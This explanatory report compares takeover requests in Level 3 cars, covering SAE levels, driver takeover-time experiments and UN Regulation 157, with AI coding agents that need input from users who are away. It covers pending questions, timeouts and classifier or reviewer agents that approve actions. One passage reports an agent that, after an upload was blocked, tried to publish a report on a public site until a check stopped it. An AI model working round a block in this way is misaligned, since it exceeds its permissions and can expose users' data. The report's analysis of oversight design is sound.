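# Takeover requests and fallback-ready users when AI agents work unattended

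## What does a Level 3 car ask of the person in the driver's seat?

A takeover request is an automated system's notice that a person should now do the task the system has been doing. The concept comes from driving automation. A car that steers, brakes and watches the road by itself can meet a situation it can't handle, and the person in the driver's seat then has to drive again. A similar problem now arises with AI agents, programs that write software or do office work over many steps with little supervision. An agent may need a decision, a password or hands-on work from its user partway through the job, when the user may be in a meeting or asleep. This report starts with cars because engineers have spent more than a decade working out what a driver can be required to do at such a moment.

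Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued the standard in 2014 and revised it in April 2021 with the International Organization for Standardization. It has six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), which differ mainly in who does the driving and who steps in when the automation cannot continue. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, still treat it as the prevalent scheme, although they collect many complaints that its middle levels are hard to tell apart.

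### The driving task and the fallback-ready user

SAE International's "dynamic driving task" covers what must happen in real time on the road: steering, accelerating and braking, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. It excludes choosing a destination and departure time, which SAE treats as strategic decisions for the user.

A Level 3 system does the whole driving task, but only under the conditions its manufacturer designed it for, such as slow motorway traffic in fair weather. While the system runs, the person in the driver's seat is a fallback-ready user. That person must be qualified and able to drive, and must be receptive, meaning able to notice a request to drive and turn their attention to it.

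A Level 3 car requires the person in the driver's seat to be receptive to a takeover request, which is a weaker demand than monitoring. SAE International compares this to noticing a fire alarm or a ringing telephone, which a person can do without having watched it beforehand. The person can therefore look away from the road. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association, says in its explainer *Level 3 Automated Driving* that some features may allow email, reading or a video, as long as a licensed driver stays available to resume control.

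A receptive user must also notice some failures that trigger no takeover request. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, the user should feel it and take the wheel. SAE International does not expect the user to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror, because the loss is not apparent and does not affect the system's driving.

A person who dozes off is no longer receptive. Under the standard, they are still the fallback-ready user, because the feature's design determines that role, regardless of what the person does. The label "Level 3" therefore reflects what the manufacturer counted on and is not evidence that anyone is ready.

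SAE International calls the notice a "request to intervene", while the UN regulation on such systems calls it a "transition demand". The person is then expected to act promptly, either by driving again or, if the vehicle is no longer driveable, by bringing it to a minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not go on, such as standing on the road shoulder with the hazard lights flashing. Under the SAE standard, a Level 3 system can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. More specific figures come from experiments on drivers and the UN regulation.

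### Who steps in when the automation cannot continue?

A Level 2 system steers and controls the speed, but the driver still has to watch the road and respond at once to whatever the system misses, possibly without any warning. Strictly speaking, the driver never stops driving, so there is no takeover. In SAE International's interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016, placed General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot at Level 2. Super Cruise does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong, so a camera checks that the driver is paying attention.

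At Level 3, the fallback-ready user takes over after a takeover request and has some time to do so. Wendling insisted that a Level 3 car must not hand an emergency to the person. The car has to manage every safety-critical and time-critical situation itself, for example by braking when another car cuts in, and only then hand over. Germany had already put this rule into law.

A Level 4 system can always reach a minimal risk condition without help, so the person on board is a passenger and may sleep. Waymo's cars are a current example, and *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) starts from them to explain why Level 5 is so hard to reach. A Level 4 motorway feature may still alert the person in the driver's seat shortly before the motorway ends. SAE International does not call that alert a request to intervene, because safety does not depend on the person responding.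 If the passenger sleeps through it, the car brings itself to a safe stop.

A car is Level 4 only if it is guaranteed to stop safely by itself when needed. Wendling gave the example of a car that can pull over when there is a free shoulder but not on a bridge without one, which makes it Level 3.

Buyers often miss these distinctions. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before the first Level 3 car had reached the European market. Some of the critics they review object that the levels treat human control as all or nothing and leave little room for people and machines to work together. That objection applies more strongly to AI agents than to cars, because much of what users do for an agent falls between watching it and doing its job.

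### A traffic-jam system meets a crash

In one of SAE International's examples, a commuter drives onto the motorway by hand, runs into dense traffic and switches on a Level 3 traffic-jam feature. The feature is available only because the road and traffic meet the conditions it was designed for. The commuter starts on the day's email, and for some time the car follows the queue, stopping and starting without help.

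Then the queue reaches a crash scene, which the feature cannot handle, so it issues a request to intervene. The feature keeps driving for several seconds while the commuter looks up, sees the wreck and the cars filing past it, and takes the wheel. The feature then disengages, and the commuter, a driver again, steers around the crash. The trip continues without the car needing to reach a minimal risk condition.

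If the car had broken down, the commuter would have had to judge where and how to stop it. If the commuter had not responded at all, the feature would eventually have disengaged, and the vehicle might then have stopped in its lane with the hazard lamps on. SAE International calls this a "failure mitigation strategy" and distinguishes it from both the fallback and the minimal risk condition. Not every car has one, and stopping in a live lane is a poor outcome anyway, so Level 3 depends on the person in the driver's seat responding.

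### AI agents and users who come and go

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a file editor, a terminal or a browser. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent in much the same way, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, like running code or sending messages to other agents. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues observed a session in which a developer had a coding agent move a blog to a different database. The developer sets the goal, and the agent reads the code, edits files and runs commands until it finishes or gets stuck.

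A user can supervise such work by watching each step. The default settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, require the user to approve every action, but many users loosen them as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval about 20% of the time, and that this share passed 40% by 750 sessions. With a similar increase in experience, interruptions rose from 5% to around 9% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it next stops. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which is still supervision and requires them to be present to notice the problem.

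Asynchronous supervision removes this condition. The user checks on the agent occasionally, and the agent keeps working between visits. If the agent asks a question in the meantime, it is a pending question until the user answers it. Park and colleagues found the beginnings of this pattern when they observed 19 experienced developers and had them draw diagrams of how they supervise their agents. They started from Thomas Sheridan's older model of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, which has the stages Plan, Teach, Monitor, Intervene and Learn. To describe what the developers did, the model needed an added stage, Wait, distinct from Monitor. The coding sessions lasted about 40 minutes with a researcher watching, so the study is better evidence of waiting than of long absence.

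Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted around 45 seconds. In early January 2026, only about one turn in a thousand ran longer than 45 minutes, compared with about one in a thousand running longer than 25 minutes the previous autumn. These figures cover interactive sessions in a single product, so they are a poor guide to jobs that people start in the evening and leave until morning.

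### Answer, approval and takeover

When a Level 3 car requests a takeover, the person always has to drive, if only long enough to park. An AI agent's user may instead have to supply information the agent lacks (such as which of two designs they prefer), approve an action it has proposed (such as deleting old records), or take over the work.

J3016 makes a similar distinction, though not about the person in a Level 3 driver's seat. When a driverless vehicle gets stuck, a person in a control centre may advise it, which SAE International calls remote assistance, or steer it from a distance, which is remote driving. In Wendling's example, a double-parked van blocks the lane and the only way past crosses a double yellow line. If the person sends the vehicle instructions for getting round the van, that is assistance and the vehicle is Level 4. If the person does the manoeuvre with a joystick, that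 is remote driving and the vehicle is Level 3. Answers and approvals both count as assistance. A remote assistant who draws a new path around roadworks gives an answer, while one who sees through the cameras that the object ahead is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed comes closer to giving an approval.

Agents seem to stop for answers far more often than for anything else. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. In 35% the agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches, in 13% to clarify a vague request, in 12% to request missing credentials or access, and in 11% to request approval. Handing the job back to the user is not among the common reasons. In 7% of interruptions by people, the user wanted to do the next step personally, such as testing or deploying the software. With coding agents, then, takeover looks more like the user's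 decision than the agent's request. These figures depend on a model's sorting, and people who work interactively may behave differently from people who are away.

Many of the agent's questions also concern what the user wants. In a car, the equivalent is choosing where to go, which SAE International treats as strategy and excludes from the driving task. A system that drove better would still need the passenger to choose the destination.

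### Four assumptions inside the concept

Level 3 takeover can work because of several facts about cars and drivers that people in the industry take for granted.

1. The person is present and receptive. Presence no longer has to mean a seat in the car, since the 2021 revision of J3016 allows for a remote fallback-ready user, but that person must still notice the request and start driving over a wireless link in virtually real time. An agent's user who has gone to bed is not receptive in this sense, and has broken no rule by going.

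2. The deadline is short and known. The system keeps driving for some seconds and then disengages, and the person understands that the response is due now. A moving car sets this clock. Many questions about a half-written program have no clock, and others have one that neither the agent nor the user has noticed.

3. General skill plus a look at the scene is enough to act. The commuter at the crash needs a driving licence and a view through the windscreen. How the car came to be in that lane hardly matters. A half-finished database move looks much the same on the surface whether the agent has copied all the records or only most of them.

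4. One request at a time reaches one person. A car has one driver's seat, and its requests go to whoever sits there. Users of agents can have several running at once, and one of the 19 developers in Park and colleagues' study was already working with two that ran independently of each other.

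## How long does a driver need, and how well does takeover work in cars?

J3016's "several seconds" is too vague for designing a car. Engineers need a time budget, the time between a takeover request and the moment by which the person must be in control. This budget determines how far ahead the car's sensors must detect a problem. At 120 km/h a car covers about 33 metres a second, so a seven-second warning of a blocked lane needs sensors that can recognise the blockage from roughly 230 metres away, and a five-second warning needs about 170 metres. Because sensor range is limited, a longer budget may require a lower top speed.

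### Between the request and the manoeuvre

In a typical takeover, the driver hears a tone, looks up from a screen to the road, and puts their hands back on the wheel and their feet back on the pedals. They then have to work out what is ahead and alongside, choose between braking and changing lanes, and act. These steps overlap, and a driver can be holding the wheel before they understand the scene.

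Researchers can time the driver's eye and hand movements with cameras and sensors, but they have to infer understanding from whether the driver checks the mirrors and how roughly the car moves afterwards. The main figure in most experiments is takeover time, which runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate use of the wheel or pedals. The manoeuvre only begins at that point, so a driver who first brakes three seconds into a seven-second budget has four seconds left to avoid whatever caused the request.

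### Five seconds against seven

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) tested how early a takeover request has to come. The researchers put 32 BMW employees in a simulator that drove itself at 120 km/h along a three-lane motorway, told them the system was flawless and needed no watching, and gave them a visually demanding task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. After about 14 minutes a tone sounded and an icon lit up. At the same moment the vehicle in front swerved, revealing a crash in the driver's lane that was five seconds away for half the drivers and seven seconds away for the rest. Drivers could brake to a stop or move into the middle lane, which the researchers had kept empty. A second group drove the same route by hand, with no warning tone.

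The researchers counted an input as deliberate once the steering wheel had turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal had moved 10% of its travel. Drivers given five seconds first braked after 2.1 seconds on average and first steered after 2.3. Drivers given seven seconds first braked after 3.1 and first steered after 3.7, so they used part of the extra time to decide and the rest for the manoeuvre. Drivers with less time braked more and steered less. Gold and colleagues interpret this as drivers trying to gain time because they did not yet know enough to change lanes. Three drivers in the five-second group made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

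Drivers handled the car roughly after taking over. With five seconds' notice, they reached accelerations averaging 6.8 m/s², compared with 2.9 for those who had been driving by hand all along. With seven seconds, the figures were 5.7 and 1.8. Even with seven seconds' notice, drivers returning from the tablet handled the car more roughly than manual drivers who had only five. Only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, and Gold and colleagues concluded that a car in the blind spot could have led to accidents with either amount of notice.

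Seven seconds still became a common figure. In the thesis *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, Eriksson interprets Gold and colleagues' experiment as showing that drivers need at least seven seconds, and suggests that it inspired similar budgets in several later studies. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because seven seconds was the longest budget tested and drivers given that long still did clearly worse than the manual group. Eriksson also describes a related experiment with budgets of four, six and eight seconds, in which drivers with eight seconds no longer differed significantly from manual drivers. Gold and colleagues' sample was also small and young, with an average age under 28, and each person faced one takeover in a simulator.

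### What 129 studies add

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

That spread mostly reflects the experimental conditions. When Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study, drivers with a larger time budget took 1.35 seconds longer on average. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29. Drivers taking over for the second time were a second faster than they had been the first time. Drivers took over about 1.4 seconds faster when the request included a sound or vibration than when it was purely visual. Those with their eyes closed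 were 1.19 seconds slower than alert drivers, although few studies made either of these last two comparisons. Age had no consistent effect.

Zhang and colleagues explain the effect of the time budget by distinguishing how fast drivers can act from how fast they see a reason to act. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before taking over. A long takeover time can therefore be a good sign, and a very short one may mean the driver was in trouble, so the researchers advise engineers against aiming for a low average and recommend longer-range sensors.

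The average of 2.72 seconds is a poor basis for a safety rule, and Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set one. Crashes come from the slowest responses, which an average doesn't show. The reported averages are also too low because they leave out drivers who never responded. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. In 92 of the 129, the same people went through several conditions, and that practice makes them faster than an owner who last took over from the car three months ago.

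*Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, an experiment on real roads, also suggests that practice helps. Twenty drivers travelled through rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area in a car with simulated automation. The researchers used the Wizard of Oz method, in which a person secretly does what the system would do. The drivers' transition times fell as they gained experience of taking over.

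The meta-analysis also covers only takeover time. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cites it as showing that longer budgets improve takeover performance, but Zhang and colleagues took that point from an earlier review of eleven studies. The claim is plausible, and Gold and colleagues' results tend to support it, but it rests on much less evidence than the finding about takeover time.

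### A request without a deadline

Most of these experiments put a hazard in front of the driver, but many real takeovers would be routine, such as when the car reaches the end of the motorway section where the system works. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) set out to measure these non-urgent takeovers in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*.

The study's 26 drivers sat in a fixed simulator, travelling at a simulated 70 mph in moderate traffic. Every 30 to 45 seconds a voice asked them either to resume control or to hand it back to the car. The researchers told them to comply only when they felt safe. On one drive they had nothing else to do, and on another they read *National Geographic* while the car drove.

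The median driver took about 4.5 seconds to resume control, or about 6 seconds when reading. The earlier studies in Eriksson's review had a median of about 2.5 seconds. Individual takeovers ranged from about 2 seconds to almost 26, and the slowest was by a driver who was not reading. In its announcement of the results, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the University of Southampton urged designers to consider this whole range instead of the average. Eriksson argues in the thesis that a time budget based on the median excludes a large share of drivers, whereas designers of seats and controls usually try to fit 90% of the population.

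The long times show what drivers do when nobody hurries them, which is a fair model of a planned motorway exit. They do not prove that anyone needed 26 seconds, since the drivers were allowed to wait. But the experiment probably understates the delay for a commuter half an hour into a film, because its drivers expected a request at least every 45 seconds.

### Taking the wheel and driving steadily

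By the usual measure, a driver has taken over once they have turned the wheel by 2 degrees. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) examined how long drivers took to drive steadily again.

The researchers analysed 37 drivers in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. On one drive the automation switched itself off every six minutes. On another it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds, so control came back when the driver was least prepared. Drivers got no advance request on either drive. The researchers tracked eye movements, lane position and steering corrections in five-second intervals over the first minute of manual driving.

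Drivers made few steering corrections for about the first ten seconds, then made exaggerated corrections for 10 to 15 seconds, and their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. This happened on both drives, but steering and attention were better when the automation switched off at regular intervals. When it switched off because drivers had looked away, their gaze remained erratic for up to 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues suggest that about 40 seconds might be a comfortable transition time for Level 3.

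These times were measured from the moment the automation stopped, so they are not directly comparable with takeover times measured from a request. If a car warned the driver first and kept driving while they looked up, some of the ten-second lag would pass before they took over, but perhaps not all of it. Someone can respond within three seconds and still drive worse than average half a minute later, and a takeover system that checks only for hands on the wheel would record that as a success.

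### What UN Regulation 157 requires

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving a car with an "automated lane keeping system", in practice a feature that does the driving on motorways. The United Nations' treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties to the regulation. It took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself while making an emergency stop for an unresponsive driver. Drivers may activate the system only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

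The car must issue a transition demand early enough that it can stop before an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, if the driver does nothing. If the event is unexpected, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. It must then follow a fixed sequence.

| Time since the demand began | What the car must do |
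|---|---|
| At once | Show a visual signal and add a sound, a vibration or both; suspend films and other non-driving activities on its own screens |
| By 4 seconds | Escalate the warning and include a vibration, unless the car is standing still |
| Until the driver responds or the stop begins | Keep driving; it may slow down, but may not halt unless the situation requires it |
| From 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", with hazard lights on and braking normally no harder than 4 m/s² |
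| At standstill | Switch the system off, leave the hazard lights on and stay put until someone moves the car by hand |

The manoeuvre has to end in the safest place the car can reach. That may be the hard shoulder, or the car's own lane if it cannot change lanes. After a severe failure, the car may start stopping immediately, without waiting the ten seconds.

Under these rules, a car travelling at 130 km/h that kept its speed for ten seconds and then braked at 4 m/s² would cover about 360 metres before braking and another 160 before stopping. For a motorway exit, the system therefore has to request a takeover at least half a kilometre before its limit.

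The car must also check that the driver is available to take over. It must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also look for signs of availability, such as blinking, open eyes, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of the controls. If it has not detected at least two such signs in the last 30 seconds, it must immediately give a distinctive warning, followed by a transition demand after at most another 15 seconds. A driver who falls asleep could therefore go up to 45 seconds before the demand begins, and at least ten more before the car starts to stop.

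Before handing back control, the car may check that the driver is holding the wheel and paying attention, based on gaze or head direction. Drivers can also override the car by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. Checking attention is considerably better than checking only for hands on the wheel, but it can't show that the driver has understood the scene.

Ten seconds is much longer than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but much shorter than the 40 seconds in Merat and colleagues' study. It is also a less strict limit than a laboratory time budget, because the car starts slowing when the ten seconds are up, and the driver may still take over while it does. The regulation also requires the car to handle the task that Gold and colleagues gave their drivers. An approved car has to be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane,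 and it must brake or swerve in an emergency without waiting for the driver. The experiments with a wreck five seconds ahead show what would happen if a car relied on a distracted person to avoid a collision, which the UN regulation forbids.

### The case for Level 3 and the case for skipping it

One argument for Level 3 is that people are bad at watching a machine that seldom fails, which is what a Level 2 car requires of them. Eriksson cites psychological research going back to 1948 on how poorly people sustain attention, and argues that designers should not expect it of them. Level 3 removes the duty to monitor and instead gives the driver a clear signal to take over. It also changes who is responsible for a crash. Mercedes-Benz took full responsibility for accidents that happened while its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, was driving, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶*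 (2026).

Critics worry about relying on a person as the fallback. Eriksson's thesis examines the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, probably because ice had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. One pilot took the controls within two seconds and pulled the nose up. Nothing on the displays explained why the autopilot had stopped, and the only message about speed misleadingly suggested that the aircraft might be flying too fast. The crew never worked out what had happened, and the aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes later with 228 people aboard. The pilots had trained regularly for rare failures, but car buyers get no comparable training.

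Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who works on the safety of automated cars, has raised the related objection that if a car can pass control back shortly before a crash, the person in the driver's seat may be blamed for a situation the car created.

Developers of driverless cars have another reason to skip Level 3. A Level 3 car that can handle emergencies, recognise its own limits and stop without help already has much of what Level 4 needs. If it can also stop safely enough everywhere the system operates, it no longer needs a driver who may be asleep. Waymo's cars work this way, and remote staff advise them when they get stuck.

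The flight 447 comparison is weaker than it looks, because the autopilot handed over at once and without a reason, while a Level 3 car has to keep driving through the transition. Lawmakers can also address Koopman's worry about blame by specifying when responsibility passes to the driver. The engineering argument is harder to answer. Even if Level 3 can be made safe, it may not be worth the expense, because the car has to do so much by itself anyway. A defender of Level 3 can reply that a car that stops in a live lane as a rare last resort is far easier to build than one that always finds somewhere safe to stop, and that a feature limited to motorway traffic jams would still have let some commuters use that time for other things. That defence depends on people being willing to pay for the feature.

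### Where Level 3 stands in late 2026

Mercedes-Benz was the first maker to get a Level 3 system approved under the UN regulation, in Germany at the end of 2021, though Honda had put one on the road in Japan that March. Mercedes extended its system, Drive Pilot, to Nevada and California in 2023. The version 凤凰网 describes ran at up to 64 km/h, on congested stretches of mapped motorway, in daylight and good weather. It cost between €5,000 and €9,000 in Germany and $2,500 a year in the United States. Customers seldom used it. Mercedes left it out of the new S-Class in January 2026 and then out of the revised EQS. In November, Jörg Burzer, Mercedes's chief technology officer, said that being first with a technology does not guarantee that it meets customers' needs. Mercedes now plans to skip Level 3 and expects Level 4 cars to reach production only after 2030. It is already testing Level 4 robotaxis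 in Abu Dhabi with the Chinese company Momenta.

BMW plans to stop offering its Personal Pilot L3 in the 7 Series, and Stellantis has shelved a Level 3 system that it declared ready for deployment in February 2025, according to 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026). *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, in the German trade magazine Autohaus, also reports that Mercedes and BMW are leaving Level 3 "for now". These accounts attribute the retreat to cost, narrow operating conditions, rare use and legal risk, not to failed takeovers, so it is weak evidence about whether drivers can do what Level 3 requires. The reasons are still connected to the driver's role, because a maker that accepts responsibility while the driver looks away has to prove that the car can handle many unusual situations. Restricting the system to slow traffic in good weather keeps that proof manageable, but it also gives drivers few chances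 to use the system.

The law has moved the other way. In December 2025 China's industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 cars, a Changan model in Chongqing and an Arcfox model in Beijing, each limited to specified roads. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driver's seat, the "user-in-charge", from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself, until the time allowed for a transition demand runs out. The government has aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. The United States is not part of the UN agreement, and Mercedes had to obtain its approvals from individual states.

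The UN is still amending its regulation too. In July 2026 the car makers' association OICA and the European parts suppliers' association CLEPA proposed in *UN R157* (2026) that makers show how their systems identify the traffic rules of each country where they operate, and that approval authorities consult one another before granting approval. The proposal concerns cross-border approval and would not change the ten-second rule. The relevant UN working party approved an amended version.

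Carmakers are investing in Level 2 systems that cover more roads. *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* (Huang, 2026) describes an industry focusing on "Level 2+" products that imitate Level 3 performance. Mercedes's replacement for Drive Pilot can change lanes, cross junctions and respond to traffic lights throughout a city journey, but the driver must hold the wheel, watch the road the whole time, and take responsibility if something goes wrong.

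## What does an agent do when it needs a person who is away?

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent at 18:00 to convert an online shop's address records to a new layout, then goes home. The instructions explain how to move each street, town and postcode into its own field. At 18:40 the agent finds that a third of the records have the whole address on a single line, which the instructions don't cover. The developer may want the agent to split these lines, copy them unchanged, or leave them out because they came from an old system. The developer next checks the job at 08:30, so a question raised at 18:40 would go unanswered for 13 hours and 50 minutes.

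UN Regulation 157 prescribes what a car does when the driver ignores a transition demand. Coding agents have no equivalent common rule, so what they do when they need a user who is away depends on the product, the user's settings and the model's judgement.

### Stopping until someone answers

The simplest option is for the agent to ask and wait. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude does this when it needs permission to use a tool, for example to delete files, or when it has a clarifying question, such as which database a new project should use. Either request calls a function in the developer's software, and Claude pauses until the function returns a response.

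Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles approvals in much the same way. OpenAI's *Unlocking the Codex harness* describes the protocol that connects the agent to whatever program displays its work. When the agent needs approval, it sends the program a request and pauses the turn until the program responds. Approval requests have their own type, separate from messages, tool runs and file changes, so the program can make them stand out.

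In both designs, the request goes only to the program. Anthropic leaves it to the developer's software to show the request to a user, which it could do with a box in a terminal or a message to a phone. If the office is empty overnight, nobody will see the terminal box until morning.

Stopping delays the work. If the rest of the conversion needs two hours, the agent could have finished at 20:40 but now finishes at 10:30 the next day, because it waited for an answer that takes the developer a minute. The delay also holds up the two thirds of the records that raise no question. One Claude Code user wrote on the forum Hacker News that they had left what they hoped would be an hours-long project to run, and came back to find that Claude had asked something early on. The benefit of stopping is that the developer doesn't come back to wrong guesses, as long as half-converted records can safely sit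 overnight.

### Carrying on without the answer

The agent could convert the records that match the instructions and leave the question pending. To do so, it needs a way to ask without ending its turn, which OpenAI began adding to Codex in September 2026. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the feature while it was still in a test version, based on OpenAI's published code changes.

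The model calls a tool with its question and an optional list of suggested answers. The terminal shows a count of pending questions, and the agent keeps working. The user can open a question, draft an answer, and go back to other typing without losing the draft. If the user skips the question, the agent gets no reply. Drafts are kept if the connection drops, and the agent receives an answer only after the user sends it.

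Asking this way works only if the question appears somewhere. Sessions that run on a server with no screen may lack the tool, and a model that doesn't know this could carry on as though it had asked. OpenAI's release notes, as copied in NewReleases' *github openai/codex rust-v0.153.4*, describe a fix that tells its GPT-6 Astra model to use such questions only when the tool is available. When it isn't, according to Vaughan, the model stops and asks instead. Vaughan also warns that if a user has set Codex to review every tool call, the question goes through that review too and may not appear at once.

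At 08:30 the developer would then find two thirds of the addresses converted and one question to answer. But this saves time only if the two parts of the work are independent. If the developer decides that the shop should keep every address on a single line after all, the agent has to redo the night's conversion.

Alternatively, the agent could assume an answer, record the assumption and finish all the work. For automated runs, Vaughan suggests using AGENTS.md, a file that Codex reads for a project's rules, to instruct the agent to choose the most conservative interpretation and mark the decision with a code comment. Vaughan also argues for asynchronous questions because a user may not read such a comment in time. A recorded assumption helps only if the developer reads it before anyone relies on the result.

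For the addresses, the conservative choice is to copy each one unchanged as a single line. Splitting them by guesswork would put some towns in the street field, and the damage would depend on what uses the records next. If the shop prints delivery labels from those records at 07:00, parcels will have left for the wrong places before the developer reads the agent's note.

The agent might also choose a narrower action that needs no answer. It could try splitting the lines in a separate copy and leave the originals unchanged, so that the developer can inspect its best attempt in the morning without having to undo anything. This uses some computing time and leaves the conversion unfinished.

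Some settings push agents towards narrower actions by denying permission where the product would otherwise ask for it. Anthropic says Claude Code's "dontAsk" mode turns each permission prompt into a denial. OpenAI lets users start Codex with approvals set to "never" and any level of sandbox, the restricted area in which the agent's commands run. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's permission mode determines whether the agent asks before acting, and the sandbox determines what the action can reach once it runs. A developer who turns off the prompts for the night therefore relies more on the sandbox, because a wrong guess can affect the shop's live database if the sandbox allows access to it.

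An agent that is blocked doesn't always try something more limited next. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a case from inside the company in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic check blocked the attempt and prompted the user. An agent's workarounds therefore need checking as much as its first attempts.

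### When silence counts as an answer

An agent can also announce a plan and go ahead unless someone objects in time. This idea is older than AI agents. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, set out ten levels of automation. At one level, in the wording that later became usual, the computer gives the person a limited time to veto an action before carrying it out.

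The coding agent Claude Code applied the same principle to questions in mid-2026, when it began to continue by itself if a user left a question unanswered. Thariq Shihipar, who maintains the question tool, explained on Hacker News that users had complained about questions unexpectedly blocking long jobs. He apologised for how the change was released and said that it should have been opt-in and listed in the changelog. He also said that he had not designed the questions as a safety gate, but that some users had come to treat them as one. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Code no longer continues past unanswered questions by default, and users who want a timeout can turn it on.

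Claude Code's question timeout ranges from 60 seconds to 10 minutes, after which Claude Code takes whichever option is selected at that moment (Tsukuboshi, 2026, *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*). Similarly, Codex's question tool has an optional field that lets the program showing the question resolve it after a set interval. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions* (Mercer, 2026) explains how to stop Codex from answering its own planning questions after 60 seconds.

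Users of the code editor Cursor have reported unpredictable timeouts. In the forum post *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, one user left eight sets of questions unanswered and recorded when Cursor skipped them. The delays ranged from 18 minutes to 3 hours and 17 minutes, and varied widely between runs even for questions of the same form. Cursor once skipped a question while the user was typing the answer. In another thread, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a user complained that the question panel stayed on screen after the timeout and accepted answers that the model ignored. A reply in that thread said that newer versions wait without a timer.

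A veto works only if someone sees the notice. With a ten-minute timer, the question about the addresses lapses at 18:50, while the developer is on the way home. With the delays in the Cursor test, it would lapse between about 19:00 and 22:00. If the developer is away, a timer just lets the agent assume an answer after a pause. This may be worse than a considered assumption, because the answer can be whichever option was highlighted. A timer is more useful to someone who is at the desk and doesn't mind which option the agent takes.

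By contrast, under the UN regulation, a car begins to stop when its driver doesn't respond, because it can't safely continue past its limits without a driver. An agent that continues without an answer may do no harm, for example if it is writing a draft in a separate folder, or it may take the action that its question was meant to prevent.

### A second model as the approver

Many of an agent's interruptions are requests for permission, and companies have started to hand these requests to another AI model. Anthropic calls this auto mode in Claude Code, and it became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans on 14 August 2026. A classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Claude then usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code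 returns to manual approvals. If the developer is away when this happens, the work stops until they return.

An agent may rarely need to stop for a person if another agent reviews its actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and needed no approval. A separate Codex agent reviewed the other 720, each of which would have interrupted the user under manual approval, and denied seven. After those denials, the working agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. That is about one stop every 3,300 actions, though the rate depends on the kind of work and how strict the user's sandbox settings are.

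Cursor's version also sends back a reason with each refusal. The reviewer can open files before it decides, because a command that runs a script may be safe or dangerous depending on the script's contents. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. An overnight job probably contains many more actions than an average chat, so its chance of stopping for a person is probably higher than 7%.

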